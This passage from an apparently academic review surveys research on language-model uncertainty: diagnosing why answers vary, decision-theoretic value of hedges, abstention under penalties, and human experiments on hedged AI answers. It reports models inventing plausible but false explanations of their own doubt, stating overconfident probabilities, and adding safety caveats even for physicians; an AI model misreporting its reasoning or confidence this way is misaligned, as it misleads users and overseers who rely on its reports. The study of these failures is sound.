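Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collect ten of a model's answers to a question and have a second model work out why they differ. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The answers differed because the question was unclear about what "in 1920" meant. They also asked how energy changes form in a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers started with electrical energy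 and five with chemical energy, which suggested that the model was unsure what a battery stores.

To check these diagnoses, the researchers clarified the questions and measured disagreement again. For Llama 3 8B, disagreement fell by 37% on questions diagnosed as ambiguous and by 24% on those diagnosed as knowledge gaps. Ambiguous questions should show the larger drop if the diagnoses are right, and they did, but the difference is modest. Some of both drops may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected questions on which the first ten answers disagreed a lot.

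### How well models name the source themselves

These methods need many replies and often a second model, but a user usually sees only what the model writes about its own doubt. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested whether models could identify the source of their doubt themselves, using 650 cases labelled by what a model needed to answer correctly. If a model failed even with the right documents, they labelled the source as limited ability. If it succeeded with those documents but failed without some of them, the source was missing documents. If it needed a clarification, the source was ambiguity. Six models then had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user a question and reasoning step by step.

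The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy in 55% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for Llama 3 70B. Since 250 of the 650 cases were ambiguous, a model that treated every question as ambiguous would have scored 38%.

Llama 3 70B came close to doing that. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous cases, but only 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those caused by the model's limited ability. GPT-4o's figures were 76%, 19% and 20%. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the model has a document about classes in London, and it asks whether she means London. This reply seems considerate, but it attributes the doubt to the question, which is clear, when the model lacks the information.

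GPT-4o did better, at 61%, when it first wrote a follow-up question that would resolve its doubt and then used that question to identify where the doubt came from. If the follow-up question has a factual answer, the model needs documents. If several answers would be reasonable, it needs clarification from the user. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood the problem.

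Models that can recognise ambiguity seldom mention it unless asked. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models identified 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Given only the question, they asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9%.

But the models were worse at recognising ambiguity than these figures suggest. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The model that asked for clarification most often, a Claude Haiku, did so on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones. Training a model to act on such judgements of ambiguity might therefore produce many needless questions.

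Models react more often when the gap in a question is more obvious. Noticing that "this chief" refers to nobody is easier than remembering that a film has a remake. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. But when they did attempt an answer, they seldom mentioned that anything was missing.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask about missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with details missing, along with a tool for questioning the user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude 50%, so some of their work may already have been based on guesses.

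Training can make models ask more often, but they also need to choose correctly when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they chose correctly, so a test needs clear instructions as well as vague ones.

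### When a model invents the source

A model can also give a plausible reason for its doubt that is unrelated to the real one. In the footbridge example, the model's stated reason was that it might be confusing the opening date with the date construction started. People confuse such dates, so a model could have learned to write that explanation without having confused the dates itself.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with models' explanations of themselves, because a model produces an explanation by the same process as an answer, with no special access to how it reached the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested reports such as "I'm uncertain" by changing the framing of a situation while keeping the model's functional state fixed. The reports changed with the framing, which they shouldn't have done if they described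 that state accurately.

Braun and colleagues compared a model's internal states on pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of doubt but never named it. When they translated the differences into words, they got "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable" for missing information. Models therefore seem to represent different sources of doubt internally. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model uses those representations when it explains a hedge to a user, so its explanations still need checking.

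One good check is to supply the missing fact and see whether the hedge goes away. A grader could try this on the footbridge answer, asking the question 20 times in each of three forms. She adds nothing to the first, the date when construction began to the second, and an unrelated fact to the third. She shouldn't add the opening date itself, because that ought to remove the hedge whatever its source. Invented results might look like this:

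| Fact added to the question | Replies that hedge the year | Replies that give 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| "Construction began in 1972." | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "The footbridge is 40 metres long." | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

These results would support the model's explanation. When the model is given the construction date, the hedge mostly disappears, and so do the replies that gave that date as the opening date. If 14 replies had still hedged, the explanation would look invented or at best incomplete. If giving the model the bridge's length had also removed the hedge, the model would probably just sound surer whenever it had more text. Su and Cardie saw a similar effect when models asked even fewer clarifying questions with background passages, although the passages couldn't reveal what the user meant.

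Nan and colleagues ran a version of this check on hard science questions that had produced conflicting answers. For each question, a model identified the missing knowledge, and a web search supplied a short passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry, but Llama 3 8B gained only five or six percentage points. A stricter test would also try a passage on another aspect of the same topic, since any relevant passage might help.

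A failed check doesn't prove that the model invented the source of its doubt. Of the 40 questions the researchers inspected, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of faulty logic or a slip in a long calculation. It may have lacked both the fact and the ability to use it. A passed check is also limited evidence, because a model can return consistently to a false answer, as Tang and colleagues point out.

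A reader with a single answer can make simpler checks:

- If the model says that the answer depends on her meaning, she can ask for each reading and its answer. If every reading leads to the same answer, the ambiguity didn't matter.
- If it says that a missing fact matters, she can try two values. A dose that stays the same for a child of 15 kg and one of 30 kg didn't depend on weight.
- If it says that sources conflict, she can ask which ones and open them, since the model may have invented those as well.
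- If it asks a follow-up question, she can suggest an answer and ask for another. In an example from Liu, Peng and colleagues, a model that has asked "Which city?" and hears "New York" can easily suggest London instead, so the choice is the user's. When the follow-up question is about a fact the model doesn't know, it tends to repeat whatever answer she suggested.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) grades many answers to incomplete questions by sorting them into three groups: the model asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption and went on, or gave no sign that the question was incomplete. Stating an assumption deserves credit because the user can correct it without waiting for another exchange.

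### When "probably" is enough

Naming the source of each doubt takes space. Explaining the doubt about each of ten dates in 15 words adds 150 words to an answer, and the reader may miss the one explanation she needs. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging doubts locally, on a particular date or line of code, so that they don't get in the way. If all the doubts have the same source, one sentence can cover them: "I'm working from memory, so check any date marked 'probably'."

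A bare "probably" is enough when the model doesn't remember a fact well and the user would know to look it up, or when little depends on the answer, as in a pub quiz. It is rarely enough when the user has the missing information. If a mother asks what dose of a medicine to give her daughter, "probably 5 ml" leaves out that the right dose depends on the girl's weight, which the mother could have supplied.

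A bare "probably" is also better than a false explanation. If a model hedges on a date because it never learned the date, but attributes its uncertainty to the question's wording, the user may rephrase the question several times before looking elsewhere. Until models can identify the source of their uncertainty much more reliably than in the 650-case test, they should sometimes say that they aren't sure why their answers vary.

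## Checking whether the hedge should change the reader's decision

One reader might check the council's archive after reading "The footbridge opened in 1974, I think", while another might do nothing differently, even if both believe it equally. So the result of the decision test depends on the reader as well as the answer. Decision theorists use "value of information" to measure the difference a signal makes to a choice.

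The engineer Ronald Howard set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on the consequences. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The work could cost it anything from 0 to 1, and its cheapest rival could bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an average profit of 0.28. Learning the cost of the work before bidding would raise that profit by only 0.01, but learning the rival's bid would double it. Learning the rival's bid is therefore worth 27 times as much to the company as learning the cost.

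The general formula is:

value of a signal = expected result of the best choice after the signal − expected result of the best choice without it

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it in symbols. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that someone gives to each possible state of the world θ, and let *U*(θ, *a*) be how well action *a* turns out in that state. Her best action is then worth

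*V*(*b*) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

If a signal *y* arrives with probability *p*(*y*) and changes her beliefs to *b*<sub>y</sub>, the value of information is Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*<sub>y</sub>) − *V*(*b*).

If the same action is best whatever the signal turns out to be, the signal is worth nothing to that decision. Her beliefs after the signal average out to her beliefs before it, so the action's expected result is the same in both halves of the formula, and the difference is zero. A signal's value can't be negative for someone who uses it well, because she can always ignore it.

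### Weather warnings and the cost of a check

Weather forecasters have applied this reasoning since the early twentieth century, using the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes someone who can pay *C* to prevent a loss *L* from bad weather. If the chance of bad weather is *q*, doing nothing costs *q* × *L* on average, so she should pay for protection when *q* exceeds *C*/*L*. He cites studies that put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for drying raisins. At those ratios, a council should grit the roads when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, and a raisin grower should act on a 4% chance of rain.

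Checking an AI answer has the same structure. Suppose an unnoticed error loses the reader 100 minutes, and a check takes *c* minutes and always catches the error. She should check when the chance of error is greater than *c*/100. The same rule applies if both amounts are in pounds.

In the earlier table, built from Sadi and colleagues' data, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. About 17% of answers were hedged, and 44.3% of all answers were wrong. A reader who knows these rates should check everything if *c* is below about 40 and nothing if *c* is above 64. If *c* is between those figures, she should check only the hedged answers.

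At *c* = 50, the costs for all 1,169 answers work out as follows:

- Checking nothing leaves 518 errors, which cost 51,800.
- Checking the 200 hedged answers costs 10,000, and the 390 errors among the unhedged answers cost 39,000, for a total of 49,000.
- If a hedge marked every error and nothing else, she would check 518 answers, at a cost of 25,900.

Without any hedges, her best choice would be to check nothing, since 44.3% is below 50%. The actual hedges therefore save her 2,800, or about 2.4 per answer, compared with about 22 for the perfect hedge. The same calculation for other costs gives:

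| Cost of a check | Best choice without hedges | Best choice with hedges | Saving per answer | Saving with a perfect hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Check everything | Check everything | 0 | 16.7 |
| 50 | Check nothing | Check hedged answers | 2.4 | 22.2 |
| 70 | Check nothing | Check nothing | 0 | 13.3 |

When *c* is 30 or 70, the hedges carry as much information as they do at 50, but she has no use for it. They could even do harm if she checked only the hedged answers. With *c* = 30, that would cost her 38.5 per answer, compared with 30 for checking everything.

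Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to someone whose cost-loss ratio equals the overall frequency of the event. That person gets a share of a perfect forecast's value equal to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that were hedged (24.7%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that were hedged (11.1%). So even the reader who benefits most from these hedges, with *c* at about 44, gets only about 14% of the value of perfect ones.

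The range of *c* in which a hedge matters depends on the model's accuracy. In the earlier example of a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, the error rates were 10.5% with a hedge and 4.3% without, so the hedge matters only if *c* is between 4.3 and 10.5. A reader for whom *c* is 50 should stop checking that model's answers, whether or not they are hedged.

In practice, checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only 70% of errors, it prevents an average loss of 70 per wrong answer, so the threshold rises to *c*/70. At *c* = 50, the threshold is 71%, and the hedges from the original table no longer justify a check.

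### One hedge, several readers

Suppose replacing a wrongly dated plaque would cost £600, and the woman who ordered it could check the date in the council's minutes in an hour, which she values at £20. The ratio of £20 to £600 is about 3%, so she should check the date whether or not the model hedges, unless she has good reason to think the chance of error is below 3%. The editor of a local newsletter might spend ten minutes checking a date to avoid a correction that takes twenty. His ratio is 50%, so if a hedge raises the chance of error from 40% to 64%, he can use it to decide which dates to check.

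The woman can still use the rest of the 1974 answer, which suggested looking in the council's minutes. Advice on where to look lowers the cost of a check, and this can be worth more than a warning that the answer may be wrong. With the error rates from the table, the hedges save 2.4 per answer when a check costs 50. If a good pointer cut the cost of a check to 30, she could check every answer, and her costs would fall from 44.3 per answer to 30, a saving of 14.3.

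Because readers differ, it may be impossible to say which of two models hedges better. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied a demanding standard for such comparisons: one signal is more informative than another only if it is at least as useful in every decision. Two invented models, each with 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, show how hard that is to meet:

| | Sparing model | Cautious model |
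|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 60, of which 54 wrong (90%) | 500, of which 190 wrong (38%) |
| Unhedged answers | 940, of which 146 wrong (16%) | 500, of which 10 wrong (2%) |
| Saving per answer at *c* = 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Saving per answer at *c* = 50 | 2.4 | 0 |

The cautious model has a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.63), but its hedges are useless to a reader whose checks cost 50. Neither model is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, so reporting only the AUROC would mislead some readers about which model suits them.

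One signal is at least as useful as another in every decision exactly when a person who has the first could imitate the second by discarding detail or adding random noise. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a general proof. If a model writes "I think" whenever it puts the chance of error above 20%, a reader who sees the percentage can work out where "I think" would have appeared, so the percentage is at least as useful as the phrase to every reader who can interpret it.

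Richardson examined five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it gave no value to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold that suited their costs. He says forecasters should also correct the probabilities for known bias, so that users can take them at face value.

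A model that doesn't know how much trouble checking would be for the reader, or how much harm a mistake would do, has to guess or ask. If it hedges whenever the chance of error is above 20%, it is in effect guessing that checking is a fifth as bad as a mistake for every reader. Asking avoids the guess but takes the reader's time. Often the model can leave the choice to the reader in a few words: "Probably 1974, which is good enough for a quiz, but check it before engraving anything."

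Models may also fail to use what users tell them about themselves. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Physicians presumably need safety caveats less often than most people, but the caveats appeared in 94.4% of answers to users who said they were physicians and 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, a difference that could be due to chance.

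### Responses other than checking

A reader who can't check an answer may still be able to limit the damage if it is wrong. Suppose the archive is closed until after the bridge's anniversary, but the woman can order a plaque with a replaceable date plate for an extra £60. If the year is wrong, a new plate costs £40, where a new plaque would cost £600. Under Richardson's more general version of the cost-loss model, she should保 pay the extra if the chance of error is greater than the extra cost divided by the part of the loss it would prevent. That threshold is 60/560, or about 11%. If the AI is right about as often as its 70% confidence suggests, the chance of error is about 30%, and she should pay for the replaceable plate. If the chance were 5%, she should have the year engraved permanently.

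She could also have the plaque say "opened in the 1970s", which agrees with all 20 of the model's replies. A quiz player who can't look anything up might instead defer to a teammate who remembers a different year. In each case the hedge matters if it makes the reader prefer another available option, so an evaluator has to list the options before concluding that the hedge shouldn't change the decision.

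Sometimes the best response is to give the model a fact it lacks. Suppose someone asks an AI travel agent for a flight to London. The agent estimates a 60% chance that she would prefer the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that she would prefer a direct one. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. Booking the cheapest flight immediately is worth 6 on average, and asking first is worth 10, so the agent should ask if the time and trouble of answering matter less to her than a gain of 4. If the right choice were worth only 1, asking would add just 0.4, even though the agent would be equally uncertain. If the cheapest flight were also direct, asking would add nothing.

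Dong and colleagues built this calculation into a system in which a model estimates its own uncertainty, imagines the user's possible replies, and asks a question only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. One test mixed two guessing games, with 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the system scored 14.14. The best version of a simpler rule, which asks until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, scored 11.49. That rule requires the same confidence in both games, even though a correct diagnosis is worth more. But the researchers supplied the point values, and in ordinary conversation a model would usually have to estimate how much a right answer matters.

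The calculation can also identify pointless questions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test agents that have to get missing facts from a person. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best decision. The tasks also include facts that don't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about everything will uncover the important facts but waste the person's time on the others.

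### Whether models respond to the stakes

A model that knows the stakes should be able to use them when it decides whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, all now superseded. Each prompt stated the scores, which were 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The researchers varied λ up to 100. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to earn *p* − (1 − *p*)λ by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is at least λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 10, that threshold is about 91%, and answering with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1.2 points on average.

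The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But they didn't use that confidence to decide whether to abstain, and instructing them to do so made almost no difference.

The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if it had compared its own stated confidence with the right threshold. These are some of the average results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable:

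| Model | Actual decisions | Stated confidence applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |

All ten models would have scored higher by acting on their stated confidence, but still below zero, the score for always abstaining. Their confidence was too high. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, reported an average of 91% on questions it nearly always got wrong. Part of the loss came from poor confidence estimates and part from failing to act on them. The gains from acting on stated confidence were tiny on easy school mathematics, where the models made few errors.

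Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. Confidence therefore seems to affect whether these models abstain.

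A model's abstentions may not suit the user. GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong when it had to answer, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could abstain. Abstaining avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry, but didn't specify how harmful an error would be.

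Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model that followed the instruction should hardly ever have abstained. Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a wording that worked well.

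Moon's own experiments show that the effect of wording on abstention can easily be mistaken for sensitivity to risk. He gave 12 versions of small open models a rule that states the threshold in the prompt, as proposed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged.

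These results suggest that models can use confidence when deciding whether to answer, but that their threshold often depends more on the prompt's wording than on the consequences for the user. The studies tested abstention, and models might adjust their hedges better than their refusals. Without evidence that they do, a user with a lot at stake should ask for a probability and apply her own threshold. Developers can do the same in software, but they need labelled answers of the right kind. When Moon corrected the models' self-assessments using one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than abstaining every time.

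### Doubts that no present decision depends on

Suppose someone asks out of curiosity when the footbridge opened. She isn't ordering a plaque or writing an article, so by the formula a hedge is worth nothing to her. Yet a flat "1974" seems less than honest if the model is only 70% confident of the year. On van Elswyk's account, that answer signals knowledge the model doesn't have, whether or not she acts on it. She may also later repeat the date to a neighbour who is ordering a plaque.

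The neighbour's plaque is also a decision, made later by someone else. The model can't predict that decision, but an evaluator can average over many possible ones. Suppose the people who might eventually rely on the answer have checking costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. Averaged over all of them, the hedges in the table save 0.4 per answer, compared with 12.3 for perfect hedges. That is about 3% of the possible saving, though most of these people would individually save nothing.

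This average is closely connected to the accuracy of beliefs. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. A set of forecasts can be rated by how much it improves this score over always quoting the average frequency, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Richardson reports that this share equals the forecasts' overall value to users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For these hedges, both calculations give 3.2%. Pruss (2025) compares experiments by how accurate they make people's beliefs, without reference to decisions, and finds that the mathematics goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper. Someone who values accurate beliefs for their own sake should therefore often favour the same hedges as someone who wants to help with unknown future decisions.

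That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person can think it wrong to mislead someone even if nobody will ever act on the belief. Mandelkern and Dorst might reply that a flat answer to an idle question is meant only as a good guess. But the model usually can't tell whether the user understands it that way, and "probably" adds only one word. The sensible compromise is to state the doubt briefly and use the decision test only to decide how much more to say, such as explaining the doubt or suggesting where to check.

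The average saving gives a rough limit on how long a hedge should be. Only 17% of the answers have a hedge, so a saving of 0.4 per answer comes to about 2.3 per hedge, or 2.3% of the loss from an error. If an error would waste a minute of somebody's time, the hedge is worth about 1.4 seconds of reading, enough for five or six words. If it would waste ten minutes, the hedge can be a couple of sentences long. The limit may be lower in practice, because Richardson thinks low cost-loss ratios are more common than high ones, and with error rates like these, people with low ratios should check every answer, hedged or not.

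When people pass the claim on, they are also more likely to include the hedge if it is short and next to the date. Someone who copies "probably 1974" into an email has to delete a word to remove the hedge, but can easily leave out a paragraph of caveats at the end of the answer.

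## What readers do with hedges in experiments

In the earlier calculations, the reader knew how often hedged and unhedged answers were wrong. Real readers rarely know this, so they have to guess how much weight to give "I'm not sure". *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how people respond to such wording.

In one experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web, and all but 114 also saw AI answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. A control group of 104 people saw only answers without hedges. For 92 people, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for 94 people, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at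 random which answers to hedge.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure.

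Some later papers describe the result as a drop in agreement with no gain in accuracy. That fits a comparison within the first-person group, where people got 75.7% right after hedged answers and 73.6% after unhedged ones. But the group as a whole scored nearly nine percentage points higher than the control group.

This gain is surprising, because a hedge placed at random has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't show which answers are wrong. The hedges seem to have worked as reminders to check. People in the first-person group said they relied on their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so checking all of them would have been sensible, and the group without AI had the highest accuracy. A hedge that fails the error test can therefore still help people who trust a poor system too much. If the system were right 95% of the time,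 the same reminders would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. A company that cared mainly about keeping users would have a reason to choose the impersonal wording, which had no reliable effect on accuracy.

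The wording also affected where people thought the doubt came from. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had hedged. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, and 7.4% blamed the AI's own limitations. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 41.3% and 20.7%. A few people thought the system was avoiding liability. Because the hedges were random, none of these explanations had any basis in the answers. Readers may supply their own source of doubt when a hedge doesn't name one, which is another reason to apply the source test.

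### Relying less and judging better

A hedge can make people follow an AI less often without helping them choose when to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these effects in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when they disagree, and compare the person's results with the best results anyone could achieve with the same information.

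Suppose a reader and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI hedges 50 answers, of which 15 are right, and states the other 50 plainly, of which 45 are right. Her results depend on when she follows it:

| When she follows the AI | Answers she gets right |
|---|---|
| Always | 60 |
| On 50 questions chosen at random | 50 |
| On the 50 plain answers only | 80 |

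If she always follows the AI, she loses 20 right answers by relying on it too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. If she follows it on 50 questions at random, she relies on it as often as she should but on the wrong questions, and the 30 right answers she misses are discrimination loss. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a general tendency to accept advice and the ability to tell good advice from bad.

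By this standard, first-person hedges seem to have both reduced people's reliance on the AI and improved their judgement. The control group agreed with 88.5% of the AI's right answers and 67.0% of its wrong ones, a gap of 21.5 points. With first-person hedges, the figures were 90.2% and 52.2%, a gap of 38 points. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in accuracy.

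Hedges can help a reader only to the extent that the AI tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a less accurate AI can sometimes lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one, if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Describing an action and hedging it

An experiment that places hedges at random can't measure how much well-placed ones would help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested hedges that appeared only on errors, then compared them with hedges based on the model's uncertainty.

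One experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could see a target pattern told an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. The AI ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. The 210 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read a conversation up to one of the AI's messages and took the person's point of view. They rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece, then said whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the placements were correct.

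Five groups of 41 to 43 people saw different versions of the same placements:

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message with a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
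| Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. These messages were often vague, and some only repeated the person's instruction. The added description identified the piece the AI had placed, so someone who had asked for a clockwise spiral could notice the AI had chosen an anticlockwise one.

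The description lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 21.2 points and barely affected acceptance of right ones. It also significantly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. The AI sounded about as confident as before, at 85.7 out of 100 compared with 85.5. People caught more errors because the message gave them something specific to compare with what they wanted. A vague message gives them nothing specific to compare, which is one way that imprecision can protect a speaker from correction.

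Adding hedges to about half of the errors, and to none of the right placements, lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 20.7 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements also grew by about 16 points. That increase stayed significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests of the same outcome, but not after their stricter correction across all outcomes. The evidence for the description is therefore stronger than the evidence for the hedges. No group saw hedges without descriptions, so we can't tell from this study how well hedges would work alone.

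People who saw the descriptions and well-placed hedges did about as well as people who could see the AI's board. But they still accepted 34% of the hedged placements. Every hedged placement was wrong, and someone who knew this would have accepted none, but the participants had no way to learn it.

### Hedges in the wrong places

Adding those hedges required knowing the right answer in advance. To test a version that a developer could use, Poelitz and colleagues added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were widely spread, although this spread was known to predict errors poorly. On the placements in this study, the model's stated beliefs distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

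The resulting hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. That makes 69% of the hedged placements wrong, compared with 64% of all placements, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Participants responded to them anyway:

| Placement | Accepted with descriptions only | Accepted with the model's own hedges added |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, unhedged | 56% | 62% |
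| Right, unhedged | 69% | 72% |

The model's own hedges reduced people's acceptance of right placements more than their acceptance of wrong ones. People told right placements from wrong ones somewhat less well with these hedges than with descriptions alone, but the difference wasn't significant. The study found no reliable benefit or harm from these hedges, though they worked significantly worse than hedges placed only on errors.

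The hedges would probably do more harm with a more accurate AI. Suppose accepting a correct placement gains one point, accepting a wrong one loses one point, and anything else scores zero. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted placements at the rates in this study, descriptions alone would score about 65 points per 100 placements. Adding the model's own hedges would reduce that to about 49, mainly because people would reject more correct placements.

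These hedges would pass a naive version of the decision test because they changed what readers did, but a fall in overall acceptance shows only that people noticed the hedge. An evaluator should compare how often people accept right answers, and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without the hedge.

Asking people how well the conversation went could be even more misleading. On average, participants rated its smoothness 4.08 out of 5 with the original messages, 3.38 with descriptions and 3.29 with well-placed hedges. Training a model on such ratings would encourage the original messages, with which people caught the fewest errors.

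Participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences for them. In a real game they might have paid closer attention, or grown tired of questioning the AI's placements.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

If a misplaced hedge on a whole message does little good, more detailed marking might seem to be the remedy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with numbers and coloured displays instead of hedge words. They gave 192 people in the United States eight medical questions and answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them right. Four groups of 48 saw one of these versions:

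- plain answers;
- answers with uncertain words shaded red;
- a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning;
- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so people relied on the AI more without getting better at choosing when to rely on it.

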